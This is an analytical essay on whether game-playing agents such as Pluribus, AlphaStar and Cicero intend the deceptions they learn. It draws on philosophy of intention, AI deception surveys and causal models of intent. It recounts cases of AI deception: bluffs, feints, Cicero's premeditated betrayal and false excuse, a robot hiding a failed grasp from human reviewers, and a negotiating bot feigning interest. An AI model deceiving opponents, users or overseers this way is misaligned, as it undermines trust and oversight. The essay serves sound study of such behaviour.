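# Whether game-playing agents trained to win intend the deception they learn

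## What would it mean for a game-playing program to intend a deception?

Several computer programs that learned to win games against people also learned to mislead them. Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bet on weak hands and got human players to fold. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, sent troops to one part of the map as a distraction and did not attack there. In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and conquest, Meta's program Cicero promised England its support after planning with Germany to attack England. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) report all three cases in *AI Deception*, a survey of artificial systems that deceive, though they rely on a 2019 article by the journalist Kelsey Piper for the StarCraft case.

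We would readily say that a person who did these things was bluffing, feinting and lying on purpose. It is less clear whether the programs intend it. They may deceive in order to win, or training may merely have left them with moves that deceive, much as evolution left some moths with wings that look like bark. Machine learning researchers tend to avoid the question. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, cite a paper on manipulation that uses the phrase "the system acts as if it were pursuing an incentive", and object that it is unclear what this means. Another group, working on lies told by language models, left intention out of its definition of lying because nobody had clearly defined intention for such models. The answer depends partly on which senses of "deceive" and "intend" are meant, and partly on how the programs acquire their moves.

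### Deception with and without intention

The dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. James Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), finds this too broad. Under it, a white object that looks red in a certain light would count as a deceiver. So would Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and accidentally leaves him expecting one on C. S. Lewis. Under what Mahon calls the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false, which excludes both cases. The verb also implies success, so a bluff that the opponent sees through is only an attempt at deception.

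A person can deceive without saying anything false, or anything at all. Mahon borrows Kant's example of someone who packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. A bet or a column of troops can deceive in the same way. Lying is narrower because it requires a statement the speaker believes to be false, so of the three programs, only Cicero, which writes messages to the other players, could be a candidate for lying.

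Philosophers have amended the traditional definition, and Thomas Carson's amendment bears directly on machines. On his version, the deceiver need not believe the claim is false, as long as he does not believe it is true. Suppose Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Carson counts this as deception. A program with no beliefs would meet the condition about belief, but it would still have to cause the false belief intentionally, and it is still hard to say whether a program can do that.

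Biologists have long needed a definition of deception that doesn't require intention. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* answer the flashes of males from another genus and eat the ones that arrive, but hardly anybody thinks a firefly intends to change another insect's beliefs. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis defend the view, shared by the philosopher Brian Skyrms and many students of animal behaviour, that a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and the sender benefits from misleading the receiver. The traditional definition used intention to exclude accidents, and this one uses benefit instead. If misleading signals benefit the sender, some mechanism such as natural selection sustains them, so the receiver's error isn't an accident.

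Fallis and Lewis also relax the requirement of a false belief. A poker player's big bet can deceive an opponent without convincing him that the bettor holds a strong hand, as long as it creates enough doubt to make him fold. How far to relax the requirement is disputed. Skyrms's formula counts a signal as misinformation if it raises the probability of any false state. If three states are equally likely and a truthful signal rules out one of them, the probability of the remaining false state rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The formula therefore classes the signal as misinformation, even though the probability of the true state rises by the same amount. Fallis and Lewis reject the formula as too broad but keep the view behind it.

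Other philosophers define deception in terms of function rather than the benefit that Fallis and Lewis require. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, hold that deceptive states have the function of causing misinformation. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, applies the idea to people too, and concludes that someone can deceive without intending to, though never by accident or mistake.

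This is commonly called functional deception, meaning behaviour that regularly produces false beliefs to the sender's benefit, whether or not anyone intends it to. A poker program's bluffs clearly qualify. Training rewards the program for the chips it wins, and bluffs win chips, so training keeps the bluffs for much the same reason that selection keeps the firefly's flash. The bluffs still count as deception when everyone at the table expects some bluffing because, as Fallis and Lewis remark, deception should be possible even when the receiver knows that the sender engages in it. Whether the program also intends to deceive remains open.

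### What "intend" can mean

Kieran Setiya opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) with three uses of the word. A writer can intend to finish an article by the end of the month, type with the intention of producing an opening sentence, and type the words intentionally rather than by a slip of the finger. The second use, the intention with which an agent acts, matters most for a bluff. It concerns the reasons for a choice, and it is the use that Ward and colleagues set out to define.

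A person can act intentionally without having planned to, as Setiya notes with the example of waving an arm. Cicero's promise to England looks like an intended deception because Cicero had already made its arrangement with Germany, and an earlier plan is good evidence of a later message's purpose. But a card player who bluffs on the spur of the moment intends the bluff just as much, so a program that never plans beyond the current hand might still intend its bluffs.

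Consciousness is a separate matter, although some definitions of deception require it. *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs*, a paper on software that disguises where it is heading, quotes one on which deception is "the conscious, planned intrusion of an illusion". On that definition, Pluribus deceived someone only if it is conscious, which its poker play cannot establish. Why an agent chose one act over another is a more tractable question. Setting consciousness aside won't satisfy everyone, though. Most philosophers who have written about intention since the late 1970s, when Donald Davidson changed his mind about it, treat it as a mental state. Anyone who agrees, and who also thinks that programs have no mental states, will say that a program intends nothing, whatever explains its moves.

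An agent can knowingly cause an effect without intending it. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To find out which outcome he intended, Ward and colleagues ask what he would have wanted if each outcome had been certain anyway. If the insurance money were coming regardless, he would not want to light the fire, so the money is an intended outcome. If the car were going to be destroyed regardless, he would still light the fire, so the car's destruction is a side effect and not a reason for his choice.

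Everyday language is less strict about what counts as intentional. Setiya describes a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern, and who keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. On Setiya's account, he poisons the household intentionally, though he neither intends nor desires the harm. Law has a similar wider notion, indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Under the wider notion, a program might count as deceiving on purpose merely because it computed that its opponent would end up with a false belief. Under the stricter notion, the false belief must also serve some purpose for the program.

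An agent can intend something without wanting it for its own sake. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot that fetches coffee. To get the coffee, it must acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, and it intends each of these steps as a means. Intentional deception, in the strict sense, is causing a false belief, or a decision that rests on one, as a means to one's end. A poker program could therefore intend to deceive its opponents without wanting them to be wrong as an end in itself. Moral philosophers have distinguished means from side effects for centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine sometimes permits a grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end and prohibits it as a means to that end.

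In another of Ward and colleagues' cases, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted to kill his uncle and did, but he did not intend to kill him by running over a pedestrian, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle. What an agent intends depends on what it believes about the world. This causes trouble for machines, because it matters whether anything inside a poker program represents the opponent as believing something, or whether the program represents only cards, bets and odds.

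### Where a program's moves come from

A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn observations into actions. In poker, the agent observes its own cards, the cards on the table and the betting so far, and the policy sets the probability that it folds, calls or raises. In reinforcement learning, the designers choose a score, called the reward objective, instead of writing this rule by hand. In these games, the score depends mainly on winning. As the program plays, a learning procedure gradually adjusts the policy so that actions that led to higher scores become more frequent.

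Much of the play is self-play, in which the program plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. This gives it more experience than any human player could collect. DeepMind estimated that each AlphaStar agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft, according to PC Gamer's *How a team of AI researchers took on all comers at StarCraft*.

A bluff can come out of this process without anyone asking for one. The details vary between programs, but in outline, the program starts by raising on good and bad hands more or less at random. Some raises on bad hands win the pot because the opponent folds, so training makes such raises more frequent. The opponent, which is also learning, then starts to call more often, and bluffing becomes less profitable. In the ideal case, the frequency of bluffs settles at a level where neither side gains by changing its play. Throughout training, the score depends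 only on chips, not on what any player believes.

After training, the designers can freeze the program's policy, so that the same observations always lead to the same action, or to the same odds of it. Other programs add run-time search. Before each move, they compute the consequences of their possible moves and use the results to choose one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, did this.

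A program can search without considering what its opponent believes, even though searching makes it look more like a person weighing up a bluff. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, a paper on deception between agents that reason about each other, gives the example of AlphaGo, which used self-play to simulate its opponent's moves and had no explicit model of the opponent. The paper classes ruses of this sort as "model-free", meaning that they are learned by trial and error. In "model-based" deception, an agent learns to target the inferences its opponent draws.

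The question about Bob's garage is harder to apply to a program. Bob would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway, because he is still deciding what to do. A frozen policy's responses to its observations are already fixed, so if it were guaranteed the pot in advance but observed nothing different, it would raise as before. If there was a choice to bluff, it seems to have happened during training.

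### Causal models

We cannot observe what Bob would have done if the money had been certain, because that situation never arose. Causal models offer a disciplined way to answer questions about such situations, and *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) explains them plainly. A model consists of variables and equations that specify how the variables depend on one another. Endogenous variables get their values from other variables in the model, while exogenous variables have values set outside it. In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it.

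Their example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone standing at a lever can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Let A be 1 if the person pulls the lever and 0 if not. Let O₁ be 1 if the five die, and O₂ be 1 if the man on the side track dies. Two equations cover the case:

O₁ = 1 − A

O₂ = A

An exogenous variable settles whether the person pulls the lever.

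An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged, so that we can work out what follows. Suppose somebody drags the man off the side track in time, so that O₂ is 0 whatever happens to the lever. If the person pulls the lever, O₁ is still 0 and the five live, so the man's death is not what saves them.

In a well-known variant, the side track loops back to the main line ahead of the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. This can be written as O₂ = A and O₁ = 1 − O₂. Setting O₂ to 0 now makes O₁ equal 1 whether or not the lever is pulled, so the five die. Hitting the man is therefore the means by which the lever saves them, and people typically judge pulling it to be less permissible than in the original case. Setting O₂ to 0 in both sets of equations thus distinguishes a side effect from a means.

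Poker can be modelled in the same way. The shuffle is exogenous. The agent's cards, its bet, the opponent's fold and the chips that change hands are endogenous, and arrows run from the cards to the bet, from the bet to the fold and from the fold to the chips. Ward and colleagues also label one variable as the agent's decision and another as its utility, the quantity the agent is to maximise. The policy is the function that determines the decision. A formal test of intent begins with an intervention, such as making the opponent fold regardless of the agent's bet.

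This diagram does not explain why chips should count as utility. The modeller has treated the reward objective as fixed, although the designers chose it and training shaped the policy to fit it. The objective could instead be an endogenous variable in the model, with an arrow to the policy. With the objective fixed, the model can show only whether a bluff helps the program win, and for a good poker program it plainly does. If the objective is a variable, one can change what training rewards and see whether the bluffs disappear. One can also change the objective after the policy is frozen. The bluffs may then continue even though they no longer gain anything, which would make them look much less like the agent's own means to an end.

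## How have surveys of AI deception dealt with intent?

Researchers who survey AI deception have mostly tried to avoid the question of intent. They define deception so that a program can deceive whether or not it intends anything, which lets them list Pluribus, AlphaStar and Cicero together without first settling what happens inside them. But they tend to return to the language of intention when they describe what the programs did, and some of their definitions depend on more than behaviour.

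### A definition that does without beliefs and goals

Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others", as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. They want to exclude chatbots' mistakes and deepfakes that people make with AI, since in neither case does a system learn to manipulate anyone.

Park and colleagues ask whether an AI system regularly behaves in ways that tend to create false beliefs, and whether it does so as a result of optimising for something other than truth. We usually explain human deception by what the deceiver wants the listener to think and what he knows to be untrue. Park and colleagues leave out such goals and beliefs because they find it hard to say whether AI systems literally have any. They describe their interest as "more behavioral than philosophical", and think it is enough, for reducing risk, that we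 would call the behaviour deceptive in a human.

The survey appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024. The definition hardly changed, but in the published version Park and colleagues add that the word "systematic" is subjective, so they use the definition more as a guide than as a standard to apply consistently.

The definition and the explanation that comes with it do not quite match. Suppose a StarCraft program keeps sending a few troops to scout a far corner of the map, and its opponents regularly mistake them for the start of an attack. If the scouting would be just as useful when the opponents ignored it, their false belief is a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car in the garage fire. The pattern fits the explanation because it results from optimising for victory, but it doesn't fit the definition, which requires the false belief to be a means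 to the outcome.

Intentional deception, in the strict sense, also means causing a false belief as a means to one's end. Park and colleagues therefore stay neutral about intent only if a false belief can count as a means without the system itself using it as one. One case in the published article suggests that they understand it this way, because the false belief was a means to reward but the robot did not use it as one. Researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human reviewers, who watched through a camera, approved of what they saw. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to have grasped it. The reviewers' mistake earned the reward, yet Park and colleagues note that the system was not explicitly aware of the reviewers, and they attribute the deception to the structure of the training environment.

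### The case for machine beliefs

In an appendix to the preprint, Park and colleagues respond to readers who think deception requires an intention, desire or goal to produce a false belief. They first argue that, whether or not AI systems have such mental states, the false beliefs in their examples are not coincidences, because they are systematically related to some outcome involved in the system's training or functioning. They say this is enough to identify deceptive behaviour. They also argue that today's systems may have beliefs and goals.

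The argument starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Park and colleagues give two reasons for its popularity. First, cognitive scientists already study complex patterns of behaviour, so if beliefs and desires are such patterns, scientists can study them with ordinary methods. Second, animals with very different brains, such as mammals, birds and octopuses, seem to share mental states such as pain. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines someone gradually replacing each neuron in your brain with a circuit that does the same job. This would not seem to affect whether you have beliefs and goals. If functionalism is right, a program does not need neurons to have beliefs and goals, and Park and colleagues think it probably doesn't need consciousness either.

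Functionalists disagree about which roles matter, and dispositionalists focus on action. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. He holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Park and colleagues connect this with a familiar argument about scientific theories, that we have good reason to think something exists if our best explanations require it. By this argument, a system probably has beliefs and desires if we can't explain what it does without mentioning them.

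They apply this mainly to language models, so they first have to argue that producing text is a kind of behaviour. A poker program such as Pluribus is an easier case because it plainly acts. Pluribus is disposed to bet in ways that tend to win chips, so on Stalnaker's formula it has at least a rudimentary desire for chips.

Representationalists hold that a system with beliefs and desires must have inner representations of a certain kind, and not only complex patterns of action. Park and colleagues quote conditions from Jerry Fodor, which are that the inner states can be true or false, or satisfied or not, that they cause things, and that the generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them. Park and colleagues say it is an open question whether anyone needs to posit such states to explain AI behaviour. They also warn against confusing the representations that scientists might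 posit to explain a system's behaviour with those that engineers use to design it.

The appendix ends with two objections from computer scientists. Murray Shanahan and his co-authors think of a language model as playing roles without really believing what it says. Park and colleagues reply that a model can learn to adopt deceptive roles. Emily Bender and her co-authors call language models "stochastic parrots", systems that predict the next word without understanding it. Park and colleagues answer that some predictions lead people to true beliefs and others to false ones, and that researchers can test which kind a system produces.

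Both replies support the definition but leave the more ambitious argument undefended. If Bender is right, a language model can still regularly mislead people, but it does not intend to. If Shanahan is right, any intention belongs to the character the model is playing. Neither objection has much bearing on Pluribus or AlphaStar, because they do not talk.

### "Never intended to keep"

In the preprint, Park and colleagues write that Cicero made England a commitment "that it never intended to keep". They also write that AlphaStar learned to send forces somewhere as a distraction "even when it has no intention of launching an attack there".

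In the version published in *Patterns*, Park and colleagues kept the phrase about Cicero but removed the one about AlphaStar, without explaining why. In the new wording, AlphaStar sends forces as a distraction and attacks elsewhere after its opponent has relocated. This describes a feint without mentioning what AlphaStar intended, so the reference to intent was unnecessary there.

Intent is harder to leave out of the discussion of Cicero, because Park and colleagues want to refute a claim about it. Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, had written that Meta's program would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, since all its messages corresponded to actions it was planning at the time. Showing that Cicero's messages regularly produced false beliefs would not refute this, since a sincere player who kept changing its mind would produce them too. Park and colleagues therefore point to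 the order of the messages. Cicero approached England only after making its plan with Germany, which they take to rule out a change of mind.

Park and colleagues clearly use "never intended to keep" to imply a plan to deceive, because they also call the episode "premeditated deception", and premeditation requires such a plan. Readers will take the phrase in this stronger sense, though it would be literally true even of a doll that says "I'll be back soon", which has no intentions at all.

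The argument in the appendix is for beliefs, desires and goals, which doesn't establish the stronger claim because intention requires more. According to Thormann's draft paper *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (2026), the main difference is that intention involves a commitment to act. When Cicero wrote to England, it could have had the goal of winning without yet being committed to any particular move against England.

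A different weakness of Stalnaker's formula is that it can treat a side effect as a desire. The StarCraft program would send out scouts even if its opponents took no notice of them. But because it is disposed to act in ways that mislead its opponents, we could say, judging only by its behavior, that it desires to mislead them. To tell whether it does, we need to ask whether it would still scout if they took no notice, which is the kind of question that Ward and colleagues ask about Bob's garage.

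The argument from explanation also depends on there being no better explanation. When a human player asked Cicero where it had been during a ten-minute outage, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. In the appendix, Park and colleagues explain this by Cicero's goal of winning through building trust. But Cicero's messages came from a language model trained on what human players write, and a human player who had been away might well write that. In the published article, Park and colleagues acknowledge this kind of explanation for other systems, saying that each of their examples of strategic deception by general-purpose language models could also be imitation of human text. The appendix makes it reasonable to ask whether Cicero intended to betray England, but answering that question takes evidence about how Cicero chose its messages and moves.

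### Training incentives as causes

*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang et al., November 2025), a much longer survey led from Peking University, sorts existing definitions of deception into four families. A bluff in poker counts as deception under some of them but not others.

Semantic definitions require an agent to put forward a false proposition. A bet doesn't state anything, so a bluff doesn't count as deception under them. Intentionalist definitions require a deliberate attempt to induce a false belief, which leaves open whether a program's bluff counts. Game-theoretic definitions treat deception as a rational strategy for manipulating an opponent's beliefs when the two sides have different information, and a good bluff fits this closely. Functionalist definitions come from the study of animal signals, as does the firefly example, and a successful bluff meets them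 too.

Chen and colleagues choose the functionalist approach, partly because each of the others leaves something out. Semantic definitions don't cover deception without words and don't easily distinguish deception from honest error. Game-theoretic definitions assume full rationality and don't account for misleading behaviour that is only an artefact of training. For intentionalist definitions, some researchers treat a language model's written reasoning as evidence of its intentions, but Chen and colleagues are unsure whether such reasoning amounts to genuine intention. They still consider the intentionalist approach essential where a system's adversarial goals are explicit or its reasoning suggests manipulation.

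Their own definition concerns a signaler that sends a signal Yₜ at time t. The receiver forms a belief Xₜ and then takes an action Aₜ. The signal is deceptive if

- Aₜ brings the signaler an actual or potential gain;
- Aₜ is a rational response for someone who believes Xₜ, allowing for limits on rationality;
- Xₜ is at odds with what the signaler believes, even if Xₜ happens to be true.

For Pluribus, Yₜ is a large bet on a weak hand, Xₜ is the opponent's belief that the hand is strong, and Aₜ is the fold. The fold wins chips for Pluribus, and it would make sense if the hand were strong. The last condition is more of a problem because it refers to the signaler's own belief, while Chen and colleagues say that their approach lets researchers detect deception without presupposing mental states. Treating the cards in Pluribus's input as its belief about its hand seems harmless, but in more complicated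 cases we would have to decide which of a program's internal states count as beliefs, which is the difficulty the functionalist approach was supposed to avoid.

The condition is useful, though, because it excludes cases where a program passes on a mistake that it shares and happens to benefit. The program's belief then matches the receiver's, so it has not deceived anyone. Chen and colleagues need to exclude such cases because they want to distinguish deception from hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. A model may invent a reference because it lacks the real one, and users may reward it because the reference looks impressive. Chen and colleagues count this as deception only if the model exploits falsehoods consistently.

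Chen and colleagues give three marks of a strategic signal. It becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender. It recurs in similar situations and strengthens over time. It also changes what the receiver believes and does, which researchers can measure by intervening. If a false output has all three marks, they treat it as deception "without needing to infer intent". That wording is right, because the marks alone are not evidence of intent. The *Photuris* firefly's flash has all three but needs no intention behind it. It brings in prey, recurs whenever the right male flashes, and changes what he does.

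Chen and colleagues explain why deception arises by adapting a model that criminologists developed for employee fraud. They argue that a system deceives only when it has an incentive to deceive, the capability to do so, and a trigger in its surroundings. They trace the incentive to training. A system may copy deception from the human text it learns from. Its designers may reward something that is easier to achieve by deceiving than by doing what they wanted. Or the system may acquire a goal that differs from the intended one, even when the reward is sound.

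None of these fits a poker program that learned by playing against itself. It had no human bluffs to copy, and its designers wanted to reward it for winning chips. It need not have learned the wrong goal either, because a sound objective is enough to produce bluffing in a game with hidden cards.

In what Chen and colleagues call deceptive reinforcement learning, the designers reward the deception itself. The agent has a true reward r, and an observer considers several rewards that the agent might be pursuing. Training maximises a different function, L, which depends on both how well the agent does its task and what the observer infers about its goals. An agent might hide its goal by choosing actions that would serve several goals equally well. Or, much as in a feint, it might act as if it were pursuing a false goal, often making less progress towards its real one. A poker program's score,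 by contrast, depends only on chips, so its opponents' false beliefs can help it only by helping it win chips.

Chen and colleagues treat reward as a cause of deception but decline to infer that the system intends it. These positions are compatible, because the reward objective can explain why a program has a certain policy without being the program's reason for acting, just as natural selection explains the firefly's flash. But they also describe incentives as "intrinsic driving tendencies" that a model internalises, and as a potential motivation for deception. An employee who falsifies the accounts has a motive of his own, but whether training gives a program anything comparable is the question in dispute, so the analogy with fraud cannot settle it.

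In their catalogue of deceptive behaviour, they also describe bluffing as deliberate and write that feinting requires "strategic foresight and a deep understanding of opponent psychology", with AlphaStar as their example. Their definition of deception requires none of this. If feinting did require such an understanding, anyone calling AlphaStar's troop movements a feint would first have to show that AlphaStar had it.

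### Objections from other academics

When Park and colleagues published their survey in *Patterns*, the Science Media Centre, a British press office, collected comments from five academics, and several of the comments concerned intention. In *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving* (2024), Michael Rovatsos, a professor of artificial intelligence at Edinburgh, wrote that AI systems "have no concept of deceiving or any intention to do so". He argued that they learn to optimise their behaviour using every available option, and that words like "betrayal" only confuse matters. He added that bluffing in poker and backstabbing in Diplomacy are within the rules, and that human players know they might be deceived.

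Park and colleagues could accept most of this, since their definition requires neither a concept of deceiving nor an intention to deceive. But Rovatsos hasn't shown that the intention is missing. On the functionalist view, optimising in a sufficiently complex way might be part of having a goal, so the optimising doesn't prove that there is no goal. An agent can also intend to deceive without having the concept of deception. A small child who hides behind a curtain so that her brother will think she has left the room needs some grasp of what he will think, but she may never have thought about deception as such.

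This suggests a better version of the objection, that game-playing programs do not represent what their opponents believe. Park and colleagues concede in the published article that only some of their cases are best explained by the system representing its user's beliefs. Rovatsos may well be right about some programs, but we would have to examine each one to find out. His point about the rules matters less here, because human poker players intend their bluffs even though the rules permit bluffing.

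Harin Sellahewa, dean of computing, law and psychology at the University of Buckingham, doubted that the systems had acted "intentionally", meaning with conscious awareness. He observed that in most of the examples, training teaches a system to maximise a reward, and a human programmer sets the criteria for success. Park and colleagues have an answer to the point about consciousness, arguing in their appendix that beliefs and goals probably do not require it. Sellahewa could reply that intention does, but he would need an argument for this.

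His second point confuses the end with the means. A soldier ordered to take a hill may decide to stage a false attack on the far side. He did not choose the objective, but he intends the false attack. The survey's cases include a negotiating program from Meta that learned to feign interest in items it had no use for, so that it could later give them up as if making a concession. Its developers wrote that it had learned to deceive "without any explicit human design". They chose what it would be rewarded for, and training produced the deception. So the programmer's choice of goal does not show that the deception was the programmer's. Whether the goal became the program's own remains an open question. Daniel Chávez Heras of King's College London also raises it, and he regards whoever supplies the goals as part of the system.

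Anthony Cohn, professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, was more favourable. He warned against attributing human qualities to machines, but thought Park and colleagues had taken care to avoid this by looking only at whether a system's behaviour has the effect of creating false beliefs. On this basis, he found their case convincing. Cohn is right that their definition doesn't require a system to know it is lying, but it does require a connection with some other outcome as well as an effect on beliefs. Park and colleagues also use the language of intent in the same article, in their statement about what Cicero "never intended to keep".

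Readers can easily take the survey to be about intentional lying. In June 2024, the website Futurism reported on it and another study, saying that AI models were apparently "getting better at lying on purpose". *AI deception?* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, objected to the phrase "on purpose". It complained that both the news story and the studies attributed intentions to chatbots without seriously discussing the philosophical problems. It also pointed out that people had been writing poker and bridge programs for decades without anyone describing them that way.

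A reader, Jonathan Cohen, replied in the comments that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had long emphasised how naturally we say such things about chess computers. In Cohen's summary, Dennett held that a system literally has intentional states if attributing them to it helps us predict or explain it. This would make it easy to show that Pluribus intends its bluffs. But Cohen thought it would also let us say that lightning wants to find the easiest path to the ground, and that Dennett seemed willing to accept this. Someone who asks whether Pluribus intends its bluffs presumably wants to know more than whether it is convenient to talk as if it does.

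### Errors, reflexes and side effects

*Domain-independent deception*, a 2025 taxonomy, starts from a definition of deception as an intentional act of manipulation to gain compliance. Because intentions are hard to establish, it replaces intention with a test of whether exposing the manipulation or its goal would make compliance much less likely. A bluff easily passes this test, because the opponent wouldn't fold if he could see the program's weak hand.

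But exposure shows only why the receiver acted as he did. Suppose the StarCraft program's opponent moves his army to meet the scouts. If he knew they were only scouts, he would leave it where it was, just as he would if he knew the movement was a feint. The revised definition no longer begins with intention, but it can exclude the scouts only through its remaining words, which still describe the manipulation as "designed to gain compliance" and its effects as "intended to achieve the goals".

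Thormann argues that purely behavioural definitions also handle errors and reflexes poorly. In one of his examples, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, and she convinces John that it is Tuesday when it is Monday. She does this because she hates it when he belittles her, so his false belief serves her goals, but she has made an honest mistake. When an opossum feigns death whenever it meets a predator, the predator's false belief helps it survive, but the opossum may be acting by reflex, without aiming to make the predator believe anything.

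Thormann mainly criticises two recent definitions that avoid attributing inner states to the deceiver. One is from Dung (2025), *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, which gives a minimal condition for being capable of deception and then describes how systems that meet it differ, for example in skill and awareness of their situation. According to Thormann, the condition is that a system can cause false beliefs through behaviour that occurs because those beliefs further its goals. Dung counts something as a goal if attributing it helps to explain or predict behaviour. By this standard, the opossum and a poker program that bluffs well are both capable of deception.

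To separate strategic deception from these simpler kinds, Thormann proposes weaker counterparts of belief and desire, called g-beliefs and g-desires ("g" for "generalized"). These are inner states that together produce behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if its g-beliefs are true. The two must also be separable, so that changing one while keeping the other can change the system's behaviour. A thermostat barely qualifies because it can combine different temperature readings with different target settings, while a reflex that always produces the same response to the same stimulus does not qualify.

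On this account, a system strategically deceives someone if it causes them to g-believe something false that it g-believes to be false, because it g-desires this result and g-believes that its behaviour will produce it. Thormann imagines a program that has learned a game by playing against people or other programs. It has developed states that track whether a certain move will make the opponent believe something, and it makes the move exactly when that belief would improve its chances of winning. This program would deceive strategically, though only about matters within the game. Another program might make the same moves without tracking the opponent's beliefs, and an observer who saw only a few games might be unable to tell the two apart.

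Even the first program would not necessarily intend its deceptions the way a person does. Thormann concedes that his definition is not adequate for systems with genuine beliefs and intentions, and his standard for a g-desire is low enough to include a thermostat. On his account, an inner state counts as a g-desire because of what it was selected, trained or designed to do, so it can remain one after it stops being useful. If a frozen program went on bluffing after its bluffs had stopped working, Thormann could still say that it g-desired the opponent's mistake.

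## How can a causal model test what an agent intends?

Thormann looks for an agent's aims in its inner states, which are hard to identify in a trained program. Another approach is to write down what an agent believes and values, and work out what it would have preferred if certain outcomes had been guaranteed. The question about Bob's garage already works this way, but turning it into a test for a poker or StarCraft program takes more care, because the program acts under uncertainty, meets many opponents and may have several reasons for one move.

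### Beliefs, utilities and alternatives

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an agent by the probabilities it assigns to the causal models and circumstances it thinks possible, and by a utility function that gives a number to every way the variables could turn out. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, the average utility weighted by probability. This lets them calculate what the agent would have done in situations that never arose.

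Suppose the agent does *a*. It intends to affect a variable O if some alternative *a′* would have been at least as good as *a*, had O been certain to take the value that *a* would give it. In symbols:

E[utility of *a*] ≤ E[utility of *a′*, with O fixed as it would be under *a*]

An agent can have more than one sufficient reason to act. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man plants a bomb at the table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 units of utility to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing one death at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead allow the test to fix a set of several outcomes at once, and the agent intends every outcome in the set. The set must be minimal, meaning that fixing only part of it would not make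 an alternative as good. Otherwise we could add any bystander's death to the set and call that intended too.

The result also depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, take one that pays the same and pleases his parents, or take no job. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, and he subtracts 1 for having to work. He takes the first job, which is worth 7 in total. Staying unemployed would be at least as good only if he were sure of getting both the money and his girlfriend's admiration anyway, so by that comparison he intends both. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because either job would pay him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the alternatives the reference set, and accept that people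 may disagree about what belongs in it. For a feint, the natural alternative is to attack without one. A poker player who bluffs could instead have folded, checked or made a smaller bet, and these comparisons may give different answers about what the player intends.

People may also disagree about which variables to include. In the version of the trolley problem where the side track loops back, the model might have one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death. The person who pulls the lever then intends the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, that person intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single-variable model suits someone who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

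A bluff raises the same difficulty. If an arrow runs directly from the bet to the fold, we can use the model to show that a program intends the fold, but the model has no variable for what the opponent believes. If we put the opponent's belief between the bet and the fold, guaranteeing the belief also guarantees the fold, so the program intends the belief as well. But the model is supposed to represent the world as the agent sees it, so we may add the belief only if we have reason to think the program takes account of it.

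### The recommender example

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value that variable takes. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation fails and the patient dies, she did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition of intending to *bring about* an outcome. An agent intends to bring about an outcome when it intends to affect the variable, it thinks the outcome is possible, and no other outcome it thinks possible is better for it.

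Ward and colleagues find two faults in this addition, using the example of an app that recommends videos. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the app knows which he prefers. It can show him comedy, drama or something addictive. He watches if the video suits his taste or is addictive, and the app gets a utility of 1 if he watches and 0 if he doesn't. Now suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the app, though it can't make him fall asleep.

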